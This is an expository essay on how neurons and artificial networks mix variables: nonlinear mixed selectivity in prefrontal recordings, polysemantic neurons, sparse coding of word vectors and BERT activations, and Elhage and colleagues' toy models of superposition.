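Let a be 1 when a sound is loud and 0 when it is soft, and let b be 1 when a light is bright and 0 when it is dim. An animal should respond when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose one neuron's activity equals a and another's equals b. A linear readout computes the weighted sum ua + vb and responds if it exceeds a threshold.

No choice of weights works, because the two conditions that require a response have the same combined score, u + v, as the two that don't. For the same reason, no readout of the semi-local code can pick out only red circles and blue squares.

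A third neuron with activity a + b doesn't help, because any weight on it is equivalent to extra weight on the first two. Fusi and colleagues call this linear mixed selectivity. A neuron with activity ab, which fires only when both are 1, solves the problem:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three activities, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time. For these values, a neuron can compute ab as ReLU(a + b − 1). Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart likewise added units for pairs of letters to separate words from non-words.

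When neurons respond only to a, to b or to a linear mixture of them, the four conditions are four points in a plane. The nonlinear neuron moves one of these points out of the plane. There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout can implement 14 of them without the nonlinear neuron and all 16 with it.

For two variables with k values each, Fusi and colleagues calculate that purely selective neurons span at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting one for the offset from the origin, whereas neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can span k². The gap grows with k, and at k = 10 it is 19 dimensions against 100. The purely selective neurons still encode all the information about both variables, but a linear readout can compute far fewer functions of them.

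The neurons must also prefer different combinations. Random input weights and a threshold are enough to produce varied nonlinear mixtures without careful design. The wiring of the fruit fly's olfactory system suggests that it may expand its representations in this way.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. On each trial the monkey saw two objects in sequence, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember both and their order. It then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition) or picked out the two objects in the right order (recall). The twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test make 24 conditions.

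The researchers first tested whether the population needed neurons with a clear preference for each variable. They altered the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished, for example, recognition from recall. They could still decode which test the monkey was doing from the activity of the whole population, because the neurons' responses to combinations of variables retained that information.

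They then measured dimensionality by counting the ways a linear readout could divide the 24 conditions into two groups. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible divisions. For a given division, they trained a readout on some trials and tested it on others. Separate test trials are essential because random fluctuations push points out of a plane, making some divisions possible on one set of trials that fail on the next. The number of divisions that pass the test grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's responses.

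The recorded neurons reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. A simulated population of purely selective neurons fell far short, because it is limited to eight: one for the offset, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the kind of test. This limit follows from the same reasoning as the 2k − 1 above. By a standard counting theorem, a linear readout of eight dimensions can implement at most about 5% of the 16.8 million divisions.

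When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality of the neural responses collapsed. A decoder could still identify both objects accurately on error trials, so the mistakes do not seem to come from failing to see or remember one of them. Instead, the nonlinear part of the responses had changed. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys still had the information but not in a format that later neurons could use. This fits the theory well, but it is a correlation, and something else, such as a lapse in concentration, could have caused both the collapse and the error.

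Later evidence on errors is mixed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that in mice that combined two visual cues to choose a direction, the XOR information per neuron in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, was 86% lower on error trials. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found no appreciable difference between correct and error trials in monkeys that compared the positions of two squares shown three seconds apart.

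Nonlinear mixing was also rare in Dang and colleagues' data. In the prefrontal cortex, 8.7% of 404 neurons changed their preference for position depending on whether the square came first or second, as did 4.4% of 654 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. They used a 5% significance level, so about 5% of neurons would pass by chance, and the parietal figure is below that. A small share doesn't rule out a large benefit, since one nonlinear neuron among three is enough for XOR. But the collapse on error trials seems to depend on the task and the brain area.

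### Separating conditions and generalising across them

High dimensionality can make generalization worse. In the extreme case, each of the four combinations of a and b has its own neuron, and a linear readout can implement any rule. But if the readout learns to detect a loud sound using only trials with a dim light, it puts weight on the neuron for "loud and dim" and learns nothing about the neuron for "loud and bright", so it fails when the light is bright. If one neuron responds to a alone, the readout learned in dim light also works in bright light.

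Noise causes a similar problem. Nonlinear mixing can make two similar stimuli easier to distinguish by pushing the responses to them further apart, but it also pushes apart the responses to noisy versions of the same stimulus. Fusi and colleagues give the example of an animal judging which ear receives the louder sound. Only the difference between the two ears matters, so a readout trained on a few examples does better if the brain first reduces its two-dimensional input to that difference. They expect the brain to discard irrelevant variation and expand the rest into many dimensions.

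According to *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015), codes that mix variables nonlinearly but keep few neurons active at a time can best balance separating different stimuli with responding consistently to noisy versions of the same stimulus.

Learning seems to move the prefrontal cortex along this trade-off. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons in two macaques, starting from the animals' first session with an XOR rule. Each trial showed a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond, and only blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, but over 25 sessions they increasingly looked away early on unrewarded trials, which showed that they were learning the rule.

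At first a linear decoder could read out colour, shape and the XOR of the two, as expected from neurons that mix the variables at random. By the last quarter of training, colour and shape were harder to decode, and so was the shape's width, which never affected the reward. The XOR remained as easy to decode. Average decoding accuracy fell across all 35 ways to divide the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups. When the researchers introduced new stimuli under the same rule, the activity for old and new stimuli came to line up along a shared axis, so one readout could work for both.

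Rigotti's monkeys were already trained, yet their prefrontal activity had the maximum dimensionality, probably because they had to be ready for two kinds of test on twelve sequences, while Wójcik's animals practised a single rule. Dang and colleagues saw nonlinear mixing increase within a single session as monkeys learned where that day's stimuli tended to appear, so the direction of change with learning also depends on the timescale.

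### When mixing hides the parts

Rigotti's readouts classified whole conditions, which is a different problem from recovering each variable separately. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, found that mixing can make separate recovery much harder. They started by observing that when two objects are in view, many neurons in visual areas respond with roughly a weighted average of their responses to each object alone.

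Suppose that two neurons respond to stimuli of strengths s₁ and s₂ with activities

r₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂ and r₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.6s₂.

If each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1, estimating the first stimulus, s₁, as 3r₁ − 2r₂ gives a variance of 9 + 4 = 13. Without mixing, a neuron that responded to s₁ alone at half strength would give an estimate with a variance of only 4. Mixing also usually did more damage than halving the neurons' gain or doubling their variability in Orhan and Ma's much more detailed model, and the damage grows with the number of objects. They suggest that attention helps mainly by selecting one object from the mixture, rather than by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

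Differences in mixing weights between neurons reduce the damage, as does a particular pattern of correlated noise. Some mixing does no damage at all. With

r₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and r₂ = −0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂,

the estimate 0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂ recovers s₁ with a variance of 1, the same as with no mixing. Both neurons respond to both stimuli, but the two stimuli change the population's activity in perpendicular directions. An averaging rule can't do this because its weights are all positive.

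Johnston (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, was more favourable to nonlinear mixing. For two variables with ten values each, a pure code needs 20 neurons, and each stimulus activates two of them, say with 10 spikes each. A mixed code with one neuron per combination needs 100 neurons, and each stimulus activates one, with 20 spikes. When two stimuli differ in one variable, the straight-line distance between their activity patterns is about 14 spikes in the pure code and 28 in the mixed code, so noise of the same size is less likely to turn one stimulus into another in the mixed code. Johnston found that mixed codes produced many fewer decoding errors for the same number of spikes. They need more neurons, but they reduce errors by giving combinations their own patterns, whereas averaging makes different combinations look alike.

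### Are polysemantic neurons the same thing?

Interpretability researchers have found similar-looking neurons in artificial networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and metal poles. A footnote in the paper, citing *Why neurons mix*, says that polysemanticity "is called mixed selectivity" in neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the two only as similar notions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites mixed selectivity as a reason to assume that brains, like artificial networks, operate in superposition. It presents this as an assumption to test, and mentions evidence that some features, such as faces, may reliably have dedicated neurons.

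Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are defined differently. Fusi and colleagues reserve "mixed selectivity" for neurons whose response to a combination of variables cannot be predicted from their responses to each variable alone. A polysemantic neuron that responds to dog noses and also to metal poles need not meet this condition. In the equation h = Wf, each neuron sums the contributions of its features. This mixing is linear, so it gives a linear readout nothing it could not get from the features themselves.

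The features also differ in sparsity. Every trial in Rigotti's experiment had a first object, a second object and a kind of test. These can be described with ten on-off features, such as "the first object is A", and three are on in any given trial. Dog noses, by contrast, are absent from most images. Counting each of the 24 conditions as a feature instead makes the features sparse, with one active at a time, but the recorded neurons still outnumber the features by about ten to one. An experiment with 24 conditions can't reveal more than 24 dimensions, so these recordings could not have shown more features than neurons even if the prefrontal cortex represents millions. Mixed selectivity in such data is therefore weak evidence for superposition in the brain.

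The claimed benefits run in opposite directions, as the smallest example of each shows:

| | Nonlinear mixing (XOR) | Superposition (two features, one neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or features | 2 | 2 |
| Neurons | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit | a linear readout can implement any rule | storage of more features than neurons |
| Main cost | poorer generalisation | interference when both features are active |
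| Readout | linear | needs a nonlinearity |

Nonlinear mixing uses extra dimensions to make combinations of features easy to read out, whereas superposition saves dimensions but makes each feature harder to read out. If ab counts as a feature of its own, the XOR code has three features in three dimensions, so nothing is in superposition.

Orhan and Ma's result is closer to interference, since in both, overlapping effects make it hard to recover the parts. But Shi and colleagues point out that every variable in the neural model has a value on each trial, so interference is always present. Orhan and Ma also considered only unbiased or linear estimates, not the thresholded readout that toy models use to remove small amounts of interference when features are sparse.

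### Polysemanticity without superposition

The harmless mixture above is also the simplest way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. If "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. The directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis and loses no information. Polysemanticity therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though rotating them doesn't change the angles between feature directions.

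A function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which might push training to line features up with neurons. Chan argues that this pressure can be weak when features are sparse, because interference is then so rare that training has little to correct.

A computation may also call for mixing. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, as Chan notes, although there are only two quantities to represent. Someone could reply that x + y and x − y are the network's real features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic at all.

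Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers tend to call a neuron selective if it responds to position, even though position has several coordinates, but mixed if it responds to position and context. They also warn that a neuron may look selective only because researchers tested too few variables. The neurons that Wójcik's monkeys developed are mixed if the variables are colour and shape, but selective if the variable is the coming reward.

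Some polysemanticity may be an accident of training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that it can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and called this incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so two features may by chance have their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training then strengthens the connections that are already strong. In their toy network only one feature is present at a time, so two features can share a neuron without interfering with each other. If the features often appeared together, sharing would cause errors, and training would tend to undo it.

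*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in a trained network with fewer features than neurons. It offers a different explanation, which is that a computation can be encoded in many more ways with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones, so training is more likely to end up with an overlapping encoding.

Incidental sharing is not superposition in the strict sense, because there are fewer features than dimensions. But two features that share one neuron have overlapping directions, unlike the rotated features. The definition by Prieto and colleagues requires only overlap and accurate recovery, so the two features can count as being in superposition even in a layer with hundreds of idle neurons.

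Widening a layer only slowly reduces the number of features that share a neuron by chance. If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron, while some 900 neurons go unused. The expected number of shared pairs falls below one only at about 5,000 neurons.

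## Sparse coding of word vectors

Words with several meanings pose much the same problem as polysemantic neurons. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually about 300, that a program computes for a word from the other words that appear near it in a large body of text. The best-known programs, word2vec and GloVe, give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. But each spelling gets only one vector, so "tie" has the same vector whether it means a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something.

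In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that a word's senses lie "in linear superposition" within its vector, and that sparse coding can recover them. They published a revised version with more tests in a journal in 2018.

### Two words merged into one

The senses of "tie", such as the garment and the drawn match, have no vectors of their own to compare with the word's vector, so Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They treated every occurrence of two unrelated words as a single new word and computed its vector, leaving the other vectors unchanged. The new vector was close to a weighted sum of the two originals, with an average cosine of 0.97 between it and the plane they span. The more common word had a weight of about 1. The rarer word's weight decreased only logarithmically as the ratio between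 the two frequencies grew.

The way programs compute word vectors explains both weights. To a good approximation, the inner product of two word vectors is the logarithm of how many times more often the words appear near each other than chance would predict. Suppose that 90% of the uses of "tie" mean the garment and 10% mean the match. "Waistcoat" appears near the garment sense 100 times more often than chance, and near the match sense only as often as chance. "Equaliser" does the opposite. Near the spelling "tie", the two words then appear at these multiples of chance:

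waistcoat: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1

equaliser: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

The natural logarithms are 4.50 and 2.39, compared with 4.61 for either sense alone. The vector with these inner products is

v(tie) ≈ 0.98 v(garment) + 0.52 v(match).

The match sense accounts for a tenth of the uses but keeps about half its strength, which makes rare senses easier to detect.

The journal version derives the sum differently, from a model of how people produce text. In this model, a writer drifts slowly from topic to topic. Each topic, which Arora and colleagues call a discourse, is a vector c of length 1 in the same space as the word vectors, and a word with vector v appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v). It follows that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the text around it. The contexts of "tie" are the contexts of all its senses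 pooled together, so their average is a frequency-weighted sum of the averages for each sense. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector of "tie" is also a frequency-weighted sum of its sense vectors, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in this example. The theorem also has logarithmic terms, which Arora and colleagues ignore when they apply it. Those terms probably matter for rare senses, since the rarer words in the merging experiment had weights well above their share of uses.

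### Two thousand shared topics

As with h = Wf, infinitely many weighted sums give the same word vector. To choose one, Arora and colleagues reasoned that each sense of a word belongs to some topic in which the word is likely. Under their model, those are the topics whose vectors have a large inner product with the word's vector. Each word has only a few senses, so they looked for n topic vectors such that each of about 60,000 word vectors is a weighted sum of at most k of them, plus noise. They recognised this as sparse coding, citing Olshausen and Field, and used k-SVD, a dictionary learning algorithm by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, to solve it.

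They settled on k = 5 atoms per word and a dictionary of n ≈ 2,000 atoms, for word vectors with m = 300 dimensions. This is comfortable by the standards of compressed sensing, since k ln(n/k) is only about 30. They chose k by experiment and explained why a larger value doesn't help. A word's atoms overlap little, so the squares of their coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. Five equal coefficients can each be about 0.45 of that length, but twenty can only be about 0.22 each, and some would be indistinguishable from noise. To choose n, they ran the algorithm from several random starting points and found that a large fraction of the atoms from one run closely matched atoms from another. Merging the duplicates left a dictionary of about the same size.

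Arora and colleagues named the results "atoms of discourse". One has "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook" as its nearest words, and another has "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". The words share these atoms, and the sharing makes the problem solvable. A single vector can't reveal its own components, but the clothing atom in "tie" also contributes to the vectors of many other words. For "tie", the algorithm returned five atoms:

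| Nearest words | Topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports competitions |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring | electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | opera |

The last atom or two are often mistakes, as they are here. The drawn-match sense also has two atoms, and no atom clearly stands for fastening something. The atoms are topics, which correspond only partly to dictionary senses.

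Most coefficients were positive, although the method did not require it. Arora and colleagues suggested that the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it avoids. They also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each with at most two of 200 second-level atoms. The atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of biology and chemistry.

### How well the senses came out

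The journal version repeated the merging experiment on a much larger scale. With few merged words, the cosine between the predicted and the learned vector was as high as 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even after Arora and colleagues merged 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The cosine between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector, compared with about 0.1 for the span of three random vectors in 300 dimensions. A cosine of 0.76 still leaves over 40% of the vector's squared length unexplained, though the short definitions may account for some of that.

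They also devised a "police lineup" test. For each of 200 ambiguous words, the algorithm was given 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, compared with about 18% and 20% for random choice. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the algorithm. The test doesn't measure the atoms alone, because the 2,000 atoms are too coarse to tell all the WordNet senses apart and the scoring therefore also used the word's own vector.

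Existing benchmarks gave mixed results. In one, a program groups about 40 passages by the sense in which they use a word. With two groups per word, Arora and colleagues' method scored 58.6 on one measure and 6.1 on the other, compared with 57.1 and 7.3 for the strongest rival method. In a test of word similarity in context, their method's scores had a correlation of 0.652 with human ratings. The best method reached 0.657, but it trained separate vectors for each sense, while theirs used only the ordinary word vectors.

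### Dimensions that people can read

A year earlier, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, had applied sparse coding to word vectors for a different purpose, to make each entry of a vector meaningful to a person. They expanded 300-entry GloVe vectors to 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero, and did the same with three other kinds of vector. Scores on seven language tasks rose by 4.2 points on average. In a word intrusion test, judges saw the four words that ranked highest on one entry, mixed with a fifth word that they had to pick out as not belonging. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones.

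These codes are much less sparse than Arora's. If 9% of 3,000 entries are active, k is about 270 and k ln(n/k) is about 650, more than twice the number of dimensions. So compressed sensing gives no reason to think a word has only one such code, even if the entries are readable.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder, five years before Sharkey and colleagues tried one for superposition. The SPINE autoencoder had 1,000 hidden units and a ReLU capped at 1. One penalty kept each unit's average activation near or below 0.15, and another pushed activations towards 0 or 1. On the word intrusion test, the score for GloVe vectors rose from 23% to 68%, compared with 28% for Faruqui's method. The two studies reached different results on how readable the starting vectors were, probably in part because Faruqui and colleagues tested the entries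 that varied most across the vocabulary, while Subramanian and colleagues chose entries at random. Subramanian and colleagues also tuned their autoencoder with an automatic measure that tracks human judgements of coherence, which gave it an advantage on this test.

Olshausen returned to the subject as a co-author of *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The team learned 1,000 atoms and could interpret more than 90% of them. "Apple" split into atoms for technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "King" included an atom for bedding when the vectors were trained on a web crawl, but not when they were trained on Wikipedia, which has little text about king-size mattresses. Adding the "female" atom to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding the "vehicle" atom to "hospital" gave "ambulance".

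*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoided the need to name these atoms by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the dictionary, along with 11 directions for grammar. For "carbon", the ordinary words with the largest weights were "nitrogen" (0.79), "fossil" (0.30) and "wood" (0.13), and the grammar directions included one for capitalisation, at −0.38. A classifier of film reviews was slightly more accurate with these codes, which had about 20 active entries per word, than with the original vectors (86.5% against 85.4%). But rebuilding the vectors from the codes reduced accuracy on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" from 88% to 33%. Templeton later became a lead author, with Bricken, of *Towards Monosemanticity*, so at least one person brought experience with sparse coding of word vectors to the work on sparse autoencoders for language models.

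### Faces, captions and sentences

Goh (2016) extended the idea from word vectors to deeper networks in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, under the heading "Ideas in Sparse Superposition". Goh credited Arora and colleagues with finding sparse structure in word2vec and, like them, used k-SVD. The first network Goh examined compressed each photograph of a face into a vector and reconstructed the photograph from it. The atoms found in its vectors corresponded to features such as head angle, lighting and facial hair, and adding an atom to a face's vector changed the reconstructed face accordingly.

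The second network wrote captions for photographs, and the atoms helped explain an error. One caption mentioned computer equipment but left out some Lego figures. The photograph's vector included an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, so the network had detected the figures but misidentified them. Goh inferred that the part of the network that writes sentences had dropped whatever it couldn't combine. Goh could not explain why another atom, which appeared to mean a group of four, also turned "airplanes" into "knives".

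*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied sparse coding to a network that compresses sentences, and also tried enforcing sparsity during training. It argues that a dense vector is less likely to be easy to split into components afterwards.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) fitted a dictionary to a transformer before anyone had used sparse autoencoders on transformers. They studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a vector at any depth is a sum of contributions from the layers below. They therefore learned one dictionary for all the layers. The codes were non-negative, and they found the code for each vector by solving an optimisation problem instead of training an encoder.

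They tracked one atom for the verb "left", as in "the mob eventually left". At the input, the atom was equally active whether "left" was a verb or a direction, but by layer 4 its activation separated the two uses almost completely. A classifier that used only this activation identified the verb with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is one word and one atom, chosen because it worked well, but the algorithm learned the atom without part-of-speech labels.

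Yun and colleagues also checked their interpretations by changing the text. An atom for strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. The activation was 9.2 when other positive adjectives replaced these, 8.2 when negative ones did, 5.3 when most of the adjectives were masked, and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

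### A different kind of sum

By 2021, researchers had used the word "superposition" for sums of overlapping directions in trained models and had used sparse coding to recover more directions than there were dimensions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that assuming something like superposition had already helped researchers find interpretable structure, and they cite Arora.

A static word vector combines every use of a word, so the vector of "tie" includes the garment sense even in a sentence about football. In h = Wf, the sum includes only the features active on a single input. This is also true of Yun's vectors, since BERT computes a new vector for each word in each sentence.

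Word vectors also have no neurons. Word2vec and GloVe depend only on inner products between vectors, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't affect either model, and no single entry has a special role. There is therefore no neuron that could respond to both dog noses and metal poles, and no ReLU to filter out interference. In the caption network, however, a non-linearity left the vectors with no negative entries, and Goh thought this was why the atoms' coefficients were mostly positive.

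This work also did not explain when the benefits of overlap outweigh its drawbacks. In Arora's account, a word's senses overlap because they share a spelling, whether or not the overlap helps. Goh came closer to an explanation by pointing out that a vector can store more atoms when fewer are active. However, Goh took this point from sparse recovery theory and left open whether the structure came from the data or the network's design.

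There was little causal evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the explanation end require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Yun and colleagues changed the text and measured the atom, which tests what activates it but not how BERT uses it. Goh changed the vectors and observed the output, but reported selected examples without a success rate.

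## Toy models of superposition

Goh could not tell whether the overlapping atoms in a network came from the data or from the network's design, because nobody knows a real network's features in advance. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose. They varied how often each feature was active, which let them see when training produced overlapping directions.

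Overlapping codes and ways of reading them were well known before 2022, but nobody had shown that ordinary training would produce such a code, or under what conditions. Rosenfeld and Touretzky assigned their patterns themselves, compressed sensing theorists usually draw W at random, and Arora and colleagues inferred the overlapping parts of word vectors after training.

### A network with known features

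Each input is a list f of n feature strengths. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to reconstruct it:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network estimates each feature from the inner product of h with that feature's direction. The network is called a tied autoencoder because it uses the same weights to encode the features into h and to decode them. The list b holds one learned offset per feature. For a feature that the network does not represent, the offset can supply the feature's average strength. For the others, a negative offset can suppress small false readings.

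Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

summed over features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ represents how much a real network's task would depend on feature i. In the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. They trained separate networks at different levels of sparsity, along with a version without the ReLU.

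The version without the ReLU always represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest, however sparse the data were. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, first by pairing less important features in opposite directions. Eventually even the most important features shared dimensions. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

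### Why the ReLU matters

Elhage and colleagues explained the linear case by adapting an analysis of linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. Up to constant factors, the loss without the ReLU is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. With two equally important features and one dimension, representing only the first feature gives a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. Representing both, with directions +1 and −1, reduces the first sum to 0 but adds interference of 1 + 1 = 2. Overlap never lowers the total loss in a linear network, and sparsity doesn't change this, because it scales both sums equally.

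With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. When features are sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain only one feature. With 20 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, this is true of about 91% of the non-empty inputs. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The second term is zero whenever the overlap is negative, so opposite directions add no error for these inputs. Positive overlaps do add error, but a negative offset can remove small ones.

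However, the offset makes the readings of partly active features too low. Suppose five features lie 72° apart in a plane. When one is active at full strength, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31. Making all the directions 20% longer and setting the offsets to −0.45 brings the neighbours' readings to zero and keeps the active feature's reading at 1. But a strength of 0.5 then gives a reading of 0.28, and any strength below 0.31 gives zero.

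### Dropping, dedicating or sharing

To find the boundary between the possible outcomes, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each feature was active from 100% to 1% of inputs. They compared the trained networks with three candidate solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions.

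The losses of these candidates are easy to calculate. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Dropping a feature of importance I and guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing fails only when both features are active, and each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, so sharing costs p²(I₁ + I₂)/6. Setting the two costs equal gives the following boundaries:

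| Importance of second feature (first = 1) | Sharing is best when each feature is active on fewer than | Otherwise drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% of inputs | the second |
| 0.5 | 44% | the second |
| 1 | 57% | either |
| 2 | 44% | the first |
| 10 | 16% | the first |

The boundary for equally important features is higher than the one-third found earlier for on-off features, because two features of different strengths cancel only partly.

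At each boundary, the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They found the same regions in their trained networks.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without offsets exactly, in a comment published with the article, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are dense and important, they can share a direction, each with a weight of about 0.71, so the network estimates each feature as the average of the two. If both features are always active, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one or for using opposite directions. This advantage disappears with offsets, since dropping a feature and guessing its average also gives a loss of 1/12. McGrath also showed that the best weights change smoothly in some places, so the boundary is not sharp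 everywhere.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results independently. The Redwood team also found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

These results show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that whether it does depends on how sparse and how important the features are. But the toy network gets its features as separate inputs, and its only task is to preserve them. A language model has to work out features from text and keep only what helps it predict the next word. The experiments do not show how much of that task resembles storing a long list of independent features.

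### Polygons and polytopes

When all features are equally important, the only remaining choice is how to arrange them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For the five directions 72° apart, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4. The values for trained features clustered at a few fractions, each matching a particular shape:

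| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large network combines many copies of these shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only with others in their small group. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a pair perpendicular to it.

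Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity, which geometry may explain. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, and opposite pairs along perpendicular axes reach that limit. A network that stores more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive interference and use offsets to compensate for it. Elhage and colleagues compared the arrangements to the Thomson problem, which is to find the positions of electrons on a sphere that minimise their energy.

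They also thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their model. In support of this, Shi and colleagues later reported that a similar model with a quadratic loss puts its features into one large shared block instead of many small shapes.

Correlations between features also change the geometry. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, they lie side by side, and when space is tightest the network stores only their combination. Features that never occur together get opposite directions. In a network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. Someone looking only at inputs from one set would therefore see almost no overlap.

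Gradient descent did not always find the best arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each point of the phase diagram and discarded the worst. To study how features share neurons in a tiny layer, they trained 1,000 networks per setting and kept the best. Their results therefore show that training tends to make features overlap more clearly than they show which arrangement a single run will reach.

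### Absolute values

The networks so far have no real neurons, because rotating all the feature directions together leaves their output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something makes its individual entries special, such as a ReLU that acts on each entry separately. Adding a ReLU to the autoencoder's hidden layer created such a basis, but training tended to undo this by pushing neurons into the range where a ReLU has no effect.

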